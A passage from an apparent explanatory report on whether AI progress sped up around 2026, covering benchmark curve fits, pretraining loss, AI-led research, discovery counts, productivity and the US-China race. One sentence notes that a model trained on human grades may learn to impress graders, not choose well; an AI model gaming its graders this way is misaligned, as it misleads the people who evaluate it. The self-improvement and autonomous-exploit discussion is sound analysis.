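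Epoch then fitted eight curves to each metric. One was a straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Another used separate lines for *reasoning models*, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and for all other models. A third allowed a break at whatever date fitted best. The other five curved upwards, ranging from a barely visible bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

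Epoch tested these curves by *cross-validation*. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors over the next six months, then added one more AI model to the data and repeated the process. A curve that matches every past fluctuation does badly on this test, because those fluctuations do not help predict later results. Epoch also tried four ways of choosing which models to include, and its main conclusions held in all of them.

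The single straight line was outperformed on three of the four metrics. The best predictor across those three was the pair of lines, with a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared and a slope two to three times steeper afterwards. Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on that metric means exponential growth, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Some upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well on individual metrics, so the study is good evidence that progress sped up but doesn't show whether it will keep speeding up.

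Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, where models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. AI companies had not focused on these conditions in recent training. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a modest change.

Another reason for caution is that, as with IQ scores, a rise in ability score from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. A distorted scale could make steady progress look as if it were gradually speeding up, but it would be less likely to produce a sudden change in the trend at about the time companies changed how they trained their models.

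### Why checkable work improves fastest

The three metrics that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which software can grade. A company can run a model's program against a set of tests, or check the model's answer to a mathematics problem against the known one, and reward the model within seconds. Reinforcement learning needs enormous numbers of graded attempts, so it is cheapest and most effective on work that software can grade.

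It might take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and experts might still disagree. A company can pay people to grade such choices, but this is slow and expensive, and a model trained on those grades may learn to impress the graders instead of choosing well.

METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Epoch had a similar result when it gave six models tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them had the highest ECI scores of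 any model.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from ECI scores, which may explain some of the gap. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This is the best evidence that the headline trend overstates progress on ordinary, messy work, though four months is a short time to judge a growth rate.

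### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids the problem of choosing tasks. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The calculation does this for every fragment of a long text:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next fragment)

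A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero, and one that gave each a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Engineers also call the loss log-perplexity.

AI companies usually keep their models' losses secret, because competitors could use them to judge how well a company's research is going. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a series of losses for its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. OpenAI tested each model on the same sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

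The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, then began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the released models in the series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Other reasonable ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of between four and ten times, according to a Swedish report on METR's work (Techkoll, 2026, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*).

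Anthropic replied with its own curve on 4 December. The two companies use different texts and units, so only the shapes are comparable. These are some of Anthropic's figures, as listed in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the release:

| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
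| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the evidence is less clear than for OpenAI. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then roughly twice as fast, at about 0.043 a year, from Mythos Preview to the November internal model. The second rate depends on an unreleased model, whereas the sharp break METR found at OpenAI does not.

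Loss misses whatever reinforcement learning adds, which can be a great deal. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
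| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o1 and o3 had much more reinforcement learning and scored far higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but still scored below o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text, gives a lower bound on its capabilities but no upper bound. His conclusion also bears on whether companies could use loss to set limits on AI development.

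### The wall that did not stop progress

These figures help settle the argument over whether AI progress has stalled. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and news reports described disappointing new models at several companies. Many commentators concluded that progress had stalled. People repeated the claim in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 fell short of what many had expected and David Sacks said the predictions of a rapid take-off were wrong.

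OpenAI's series supports part of the claim, because its pretraining had made little progress since GPT-4. But GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss, so larger training runs still helped. Contrary to the claim, models were also improving without better pretraining. Reasoning models were already raising scores on mathematics and programming when Sutskever spoke, and Epoch dates the start of the faster trend to 2024. By early 2026 pretraining was improving again.

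### Whether the speed-up will last

The fall in OpenAI's loss since February 2026 might have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research bearing fruit at once. After the fix, OpenAI could also use computing power it had been unable to use before. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up this backlog of research and computing power. The timing fits well, and gw treats the backlog as the default explanation unless a more dramatic one proves better.

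*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* also argues that the earlier speed-up would be temporary. When reinforcement learning used a tiny share of a company's compute, the company could multiply that amount many times over at little cost. Once reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pretraining, further increases are expensive. The catch-up would therefore bring progress forward by less than a year, after which horizons would return to their slower trend. They had not done so by November 2026, when METR still found a doubling time of 3.6 months. The catch-up may have lasted longer than predicted, or other improvements may have taken its place.

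A speed-up at one company can also look like a new speed-up for the whole industry. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024 and still in use, nostalgebraist (2024) separates the ECI results by company. The rate of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic was catching up with a change that OpenAI had already made, so the two doublings don't amount to a fourfold speed-up at the leading edge of AI. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning explains both.

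dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, offers a mixed explanation for Anthropic. A jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the scores well. The jump might come from model size alone, while the steeper slope could partly reflect Anthropic's researchers using those models in their work.

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026 to match the sevenfold figure. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use the text they write while working on a problem. Benchmark scores depend on both abilities, but pretraining loss measures only the first. OpenAI may have relied mainly on improving the second in 2024 and 2025 and the first in 2026, so its models kept improving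 at a similar overall pace. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its notes get less review than its reports. The hypothesis does fit Kaplan's figures, and if it is correct, the faster fall in loss does not show that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has raised the further possibility that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how it was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into fragments when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which might affect comparisons between them. That change came well before 2026, so it is unlikely to have caused the recent fall.

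### Mathematics and research inside Anthropic

AI's progress is clearest in mathematics. When the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But a model can lead in one field and trail in another, even when answers in both can be checked. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record on the mathematical part of the ECI but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167.

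AI has also proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), but said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on.

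The following month, an OpenAI system determined how the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers, or matrices, grows with their size. The ordinary method takes about n³ steps for grids with n rows and n columns, and decades of research had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. The AI proved that the true value is exactly 9/4, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), though many researchers had expected 2. Doubling the number of rows and columns in very large grids therefore needs to multiply the work by only about 4.8, compared with 8 for the ordinary method. Both extraordinary results belong to a field where software can check an argument line by line.

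AI's role in AI research matters more for whether progress keeps accelerating. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact share is doubtful, but the rise is too large to dismiss.

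AI leading a quarter of the research work does not make research a quarter faster. In spring 2026, Anthropic's researchers estimated that the company's Mythos model made them about four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought 1.6 times was more realistic. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calculates that a gain of that size would speed up AI progress by only about 1.2 times, because researchers also need compute to run experiments.

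By autumn the effect may have been larger. Newsroom America says METR studied Anthropic from the inside and reported that AI might be doubling the speed of its progress. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published version. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of Anthropic's faster progress comes from AI doing research and how much from its later adoption of training methods that OpenAI had used since 2024.

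## Whether faster AI is speeding up science and the economy

Technology as a whole can progress slowly while AI speeds up, but only as long as AI's gains stay within AI and a few neighbouring fields. If the gains are spreading, researchers in other fields should be making discoveries faster, and workers should eventually produce more per hour.

### Discoveries since January 2026

For *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR collected all the public data series on discoveries they could find. They chose January 2026 as the point when AI's effect might become visible and looked for a steeper slope afterwards, whether or not anyone had credited AI. Totals are more informative than a list of AI's successes because they include the work of people who use AI to work faster without saying so, and they don't rise if AI only finds what people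 would have found anyway.

The sharpest rise was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to break into a system:

| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encrypts internet connections) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
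| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

METR could corroborate that AI found 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL. Only 11% of the Firefox flaws and about 1% of Microsoft's show any sign of AI involvement, so its role there is less certain. The more severe categories also grew more slowly. METR quotes figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that the number of known flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers are known to have exploited rose by only 10%. Attackers may exploit a flaw months or years after it is disclosed, so the gap may still close.

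METR judged that mathematics had probably sped up too, though this was harder to measure. From 2019 to 2025, people solved just under two problems a year from the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 open problems. In 2026 AI helped to settle one of them and half of another, and also helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, from a different list, in three or more dimensions. A handful of solutions in a few months is weak evidence of a trend, but other results make the case much stronger. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites AI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow. In November AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis.

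METR found no clear speed-up in optimisation, which means making an algorithm do the same job better or with less computing. It tracked seven records, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the time needed to train the small language model nanoGPT to a fixed standard. Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on the Elo chess scale since 2013. Only one change is credited to a language model, and it made the program 0.6% faster. AI contributed five of the improvements to nanoGPT, a fairly small share. Cunningham and Rush found this puzzling because another group had reported in January that a simple AI system improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems it tried.

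One of the seven records has changed a lot since then. Between 2010 and 2024, six improvements lowered the best proved upper bound on the exponent for matrix multiplication by a total of 0.0024. In autumn 2026, AI found a faster method that lowered the bound to 9/4, a drop of 0.12, or about 50 times the total from those six improvements. A separate proof of a matching lower bound then showed that no method can do better. The result concerns extremely large matrices, so it may not make everyday computing faster. But it is a reason not to read much into a series having been flat until August.

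The differences between fields may have several causes. People may have spent more on searching for vulnerabilities. Anthropic, for example, promised up to $100 million of free use of its Mythos model for finding and fixing them. AI may also be better suited to some problems than others, and some of the records are poor. METR had AI agents collect the data and warns that mistakes probably remain.

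Secrecy could matter most, because AI companies have strong reasons to hide better ways of training models, and these are the discoveries that would speed up AI itself. The companies disclose a few discoveries, but nobody outside them can tell how many others there are. In one disclosed case, OpenAI said that work by one of its models had made text generation more than 15% more efficient.

The study also covers only fields where discoveries are easy to count and check, which is where AI ought to do best. It has no data series for biology, chemistry or materials. A sharp rise in discovered vulnerabilities is therefore weak evidence about whether AI is helping people cure diseases.

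### Papers and proofs

Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, studied a wider range of fields using arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, often before a journal publishes them. Brand used records of nearly all its papers from the past 20 years and the full text of about 70,000. The number of papers in the AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years. Other fields sped up only slightly and recently, if at all. Much of the early effect of language models on science seems to have been to increase research about language models.

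Established researchers have put their names on noticeably more papers since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But papers also have more authors on average, and when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, output per person was roughly flat. Papers did not contain more theorems either.

Brand then had an AI model check 4,800 proofs. If mathematicians were routinely using AI to check their work, recent papers should have contained fewer errors of the kind AI can catch. But the error rate in 2025 was, if anything, higher than before, and some of the errors were simple algebra. This is good evidence that most researchers were not yet using AI carefully.

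These findings appear to conflict with METR's, which include a doubling of the monthly number of combinatorics papers on arXiv between January and July 2026. The dates explain part of the difference, since Brand's text samples mostly describe science up to 2025 and METR was looking for a change that began in 2026. METR also picked out a fast-growing branch of mathematics, while Brand averaged across large fields. Neither count measures how important the papers are, and AI could increase the number of papers by making them easier to write, without adding to knowledge.

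### American productivity since 2020

Labour productivity in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.4% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in December. Growth has recovered from its weak rate before the pandemic:

| Period | Labour productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
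| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

Output per hour is now about 5% higher than it would have been if it had kept growing at its 2007–2019 rate. On this measure, the slump of those years has ended, at least for now, but growth has only returned to its long-run average. In manufacturing, productivity has grown by just 0.3% a year since 2019, which fits Peter Thiel's complaint that progress in the physical world has been slow.

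The latest figures are likely to change. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave a lower rate for the same twelve months. Third-quarter growth rose from an annual rate of 3.6% in the first estimate to 4.9% in the second, mostly because the government had revised its estimate of output. One quarter's growth is therefore very weak evidence of AI's effect, and even a yearly figure can change by as much as AI's whole effect is likely to be.

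AI is also unlikely to have caused most of the recovery. Carollo and colleagues attribute it mainly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, although its use was growing rapidly. They do expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity later.

### The Solow paradox and the J-curve

Computers also spread widely without an obvious effect on productivity statistics at first. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as the Solow paradox. American productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, decades after large firms had begun to buy computers.

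Electricity was also slow to produce economic gains. In testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026) describes the economic historian Paul David's explanation. Factories were built around one large central engine, which drove all the machines through belts. Electric motors made a different kind of factory possible, but only once owners were willing to redesign the building and the way people worked in it. Much of the gain came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations.

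Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this pattern into a theory, the productivity J-curve. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a day, and their firm takes five of them off production to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 95 units for the same hours, so measured productivity drops by 5%. The new way of working is a valuable asset, but national accounts mostly leave it out. If all 100 workers later make 110 units, measured productivity rises 16% from its low point, although the firm makes only 10% more than when it started. The statistics understate progress while firms are investing and overstate it when the investment pays off.

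Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, thinks the United States has entered the rising part of the J-curve. In the Financial Times in February 2026, he estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. He argued that firms were moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it. The following month, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported growth of 2.8% between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, which fits his estimate. Comparing the whole of each year gives only 2.2%, down from 3.0% in 2024, according to CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*.

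Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, accepts the J-curve but thinks the gains have barely begun. According to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), a Chinese news report, Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI and are less productive for now. Most have not adopted it on any scale. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. Furman guessed in July that AI had added about 0.5% to productivity since 2019, which would be roughly a tenth of the 5% gain over the old trend. The revision to the third quarter alone was more than half as large as that 0.5%.

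AI has had a clearer effect on spending. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, but the boom has raised US gross domestic product by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the total is 0.6%. These gains come from extra demand, so they would be much the same for a while even if the data centres turned out to be useless. Furman also sees signs that AI has raised productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the simulation.

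Furman's reading fits the evidence better so far. Much of the recovery in productivity came before firms had useful AI. In one recent survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Ilian Mihov, an economist at INSEAD, is more sceptical. He told Feng that total factor productivity did not account for the growth in 2024 and 2025 and, by his calculation, was falling in 2026. He said this in July, though, before the strong third quarter.

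The J-curve predicts flat productivity in a technology's early years, but productivity would also be flat then if the technology were never going to pay off. Evidence from the firms that adopted AI first can help distinguish the two cases, because if the J-curve is right, their productivity should rise before other firms' does.

### How bottlenecks shrink a tenfold gain

Suppose AI did make research far more effective. The 41-fold fall in American research productivity since the 1930s that Bloom and colleagues calculated works out at a halving about every 13 years. Because growth equals research productivity times research effort, a tenfold rise in effective effort would cancel out

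13 × log₂(10) ≈ 13 × 3.3 ≈ 43 years of decline.

That is a lot, but it happens only once. Research would keep getting harder afterwards, and growth would start to fade again unless effective effort kept rising by about 5.5% a year.

A tenfold gain is also harder to get than it sounds. Imagine a project that takes ten months, of which five go on analysis and writing and five on laboratory experiments. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, those five months shrink to two weeks. The experiments still take five months, so the project takes five and a half instead of ten. In general, if AI makes a share s of the work k times faster,

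overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

If AI does half of a project's work ten times faster (s = 0.5, k = 10), the whole project goes about 1.8 times faster. That is enough to offset 11 years of falling research productivity, compared with 43 years if all the work went ten times faster. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would only go twice as fast. To make the whole project five times faster, AI would have to speed up about nine-tenths of the work tenfold.

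The slow part of a process is called a bottleneck, and software development already has one. Brand cites a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on new software releases. Somebody still had to decide what to build and check that it worked. Scientists have limited attention too, and many must also wait for cells to grow or patients to recover.

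The formula is too pessimistic in assuming that people will keep doing the same work in the same proportions. A chemist who can test a million molecules on a computer may need far fewer laboratory experiments. If AI's thinking can replace slow experiments, research will be held up less. How far it can do so probably varies a lot between mathematics, which involves almost no waiting, and medicine, where a trial may have to run for five years.

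A similar calculation gives a limit for the whole economy. AI's effect on total factor productivity is roughly the share of the economy's work that it changes, multiplied by the average cost saving on that work. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu put the share at 4.6% over ten years and the saving at about 14%, which comes to less than 0.7% in a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year with more generous inputs, and their median estimate was nearly 0.7% *a year*. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that the whole disagreement comes from the inputs. Both forecasts are two years old, and AI can now do work that neither would have included.

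### When AI does the research on AI

AI might escape the one-off limit if each improvement helped to produce the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. Progress could still slow down in a fully automated laboratory if each discovery made the next one much harder.

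In their basic model, better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same compute, and that model then helps to find still better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if

return to research × extra research effort per capability point × capability points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by comparing how quickly algorithms improve with how quickly research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises by about 6.5 points each time algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient (one unit on a natural-log scale). So the loop becomes self-sustaining if one extra ECI point raises effective research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

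Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which over those 16 points works out to about 9% per point, well below the threshold. They think the staff overestimated the benefit. With Ryan Greenblatt's figure of 1.6 times, the gain would be only about 3% per point.

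That is some evidence that AI had not reached self-sustaining acceleration by mid-2026, but the margin is uncertain. An average over 16 points can obscure a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been growing. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms improve. One estimate they list is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year instead of three, which lowers the threshold in the same formula to about 7%, below the 9% gain. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had risen 100-fold in six months.

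A loop that does start may also hit a bottleneck. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data from four AI companies to test whether extra research labour could make up for a shortage of computing power. One version of its model implied that it could, but a version that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments implied that it could not. Good data might also run short.

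Progress could also stall in a different way, if AI solves the easy problems and can't solve the harder ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks all the apples within its reach and leaves the higher ones to people. The robot picks many apples at first, then contributes little until somebody builds a taller one. This would fit the puzzling optimisation records, in which AI has beaten several individual results without changing the long-run trend.

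AI could also speed up its own development and still do little for the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which help with most other work. Only narrow capabilities have to feed back into AI research. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with rapid progress in software and mathematics and much slower progress in messier fields. Public evidence since January 2026 roughly fits this pattern, though optimisation should be added to the fields that benefit.

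Two of the nine economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discuss the paper in a note for METR (2026). They call the numbers a loose first draft. They do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What forecasters expect

Dwarkesh Patel's view has changed the most. In April 2025 he asked why models that had memorised so much had not, as far as he knew, made a single discovery. Early in 2026 he still thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

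Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. His median estimate for when all work would be automated was 2040.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave even later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

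Some of the gap arises because the forecasts answer different questions. AI could match the best AI researchers years before it outperformed lawyers, managers and teachers at everything they do, and full automation also includes physical work. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's results in mathematics, and may now expect earlier dates. METR's *Notes* include a simple model from February in which AI does 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. That falls between Patel's date for that work and the later dates for the whole economy.

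People still disagree about how well AI's progress in mathematics predicts its progress in other fields. Patel treats it as a preview of AI research, where results are also fairly easy to check. People who expect a longer wait think most valuable work depends on scarce data, physical equipment or judgement that is hard to grade. The optimisation records count against Patel's view, unless the companies are hiding their best results. But AI went from no notable discoveries to the Riemann hypothesis quickly, which is a problem for forecasts of a wait of several decades.

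### Evidence that would decide it

Public optimisation records are the easiest early test. If AI is becoming a powerful researcher, programs such as Stockfish should start to improve noticeably faster within a year or two. Because the results are public, secrecy at AI companies couldn't explain the lack of a speed-up. In medicine, any speed-up should appear in the number of promising drugs entering human trials years before it appears in the number of approvals.

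Productivity data will take longer to interpret. Brynjolfsson's view would gain support if productivity grew by about 3% a year for several years, as long as that growth survived revisions to the data, appeared in total factor productivity and was fastest in the firms that used AI most. Growth of about 2.5%, which Furman expects, would make AI's effect comparable to that of the computer boom of the late 1990s. If most firms were using AI heavily by 2030 and growth had fallen back to 1.5%, it would be hard to still attribute the slow growth to the J-curve.

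AI companies could settle the question of self-improvement sooner than anyone else. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. They also propose a randomised trial in which a company gives some research teams a newer, more capable model and others an older one, then compares their progress. A gain in progress of much more than 15% per ECI point would be strong evidence that AI had begun to drive its own acceleration.

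## The case that rivalry with China makes slowing AI unlikely

On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, a reporter asked President Trump whether they should. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The argument behind this remark is several years old and runs roughly as follows:

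1. Advanced AI gives a country great military and economic power (a claim about technology).
2. A lead in AI may become permanent, or last long enough for the leader to use it against its rivals (a claim about technology).
3. Neither the United States nor China can be sure that the other has stopped (a claim about what each can detect).
4. Voters and political opponents will blame a leader who slows down first (a prediction about behaviour).
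5. So neither government will slow down first (a prediction about behaviour).
6. The United States ought not to slow down first, because a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of moving fast (a claim about what a state ought to do).

Even if the United States and China are unlikely to slow AI, it doesn't follow that they shouldn't, though people often argue as if it did. Two governments can predictably do something that leaves both of them worse off. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates several claims that supporters of racing tend to combine. For instance, even if AI could give a state dominance over its rivals, the United States might not be able to achieve that dominance soon enough. And even if it could, trying might not be its best option once China had reacted.

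### What defence planners fear losing

In its 2021 *Final Report*, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan American body, warned that the US military could lose its technological advantage within a decade unless it adopted AI faster. The commission was mainly concerned that people cannot react quickly enough to cyberattacks, drone swarms or missile attacks directed by AI, so a military without AI would struggle to defend itself against one that had it. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, the commission's leaders, Schmidt and Work, wrote that "we must win the AI competition" with China. They also called it a competition of values, citing China's use of AI for surveillance and repression.

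Some of these military uses now exist. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is buying commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The paper also cites Anthropic's own Mythos Preview model, which can find software flaws and combine several of them into an attack without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. The number of known software flaws rose sharply in 2026, which makes this fear credible.

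AI could also help a country win a long war by strengthening its economy. In *AI Race*, a ChinaTalk newsletter essay responding to a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, Prasad and Welch compare AI with American industry in the Second World War. Germany and Japan began with better-performing forces, but the Allies outproduced them. The United States made about two-thirds of what the Allies needed, partly because its large car industry could switch to making tanks and aircraft. Prasad and Welch expect AI to provide a similar reserve of strength by improving research, logistics and manufacturing.

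That comparison is less reassuring for the United States today. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that China's manufacturing and defence industry is more than twice the size of America's, and that China can build over 200 times as many ships. He thinks this could leave China better placed to exploit powerful AI once it has the technology. He sees the American lead in AI as a way to make up for weaker industry.

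### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* in 2014, defined it as an advantage large enough to achieve "complete world domination". That takes much more than being the stronger side. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but failed to get the governments it wanted there. Nuclear weapons make domination even harder, because a weaker country can deter a stronger one as long as a few of its missiles would survive an attack.

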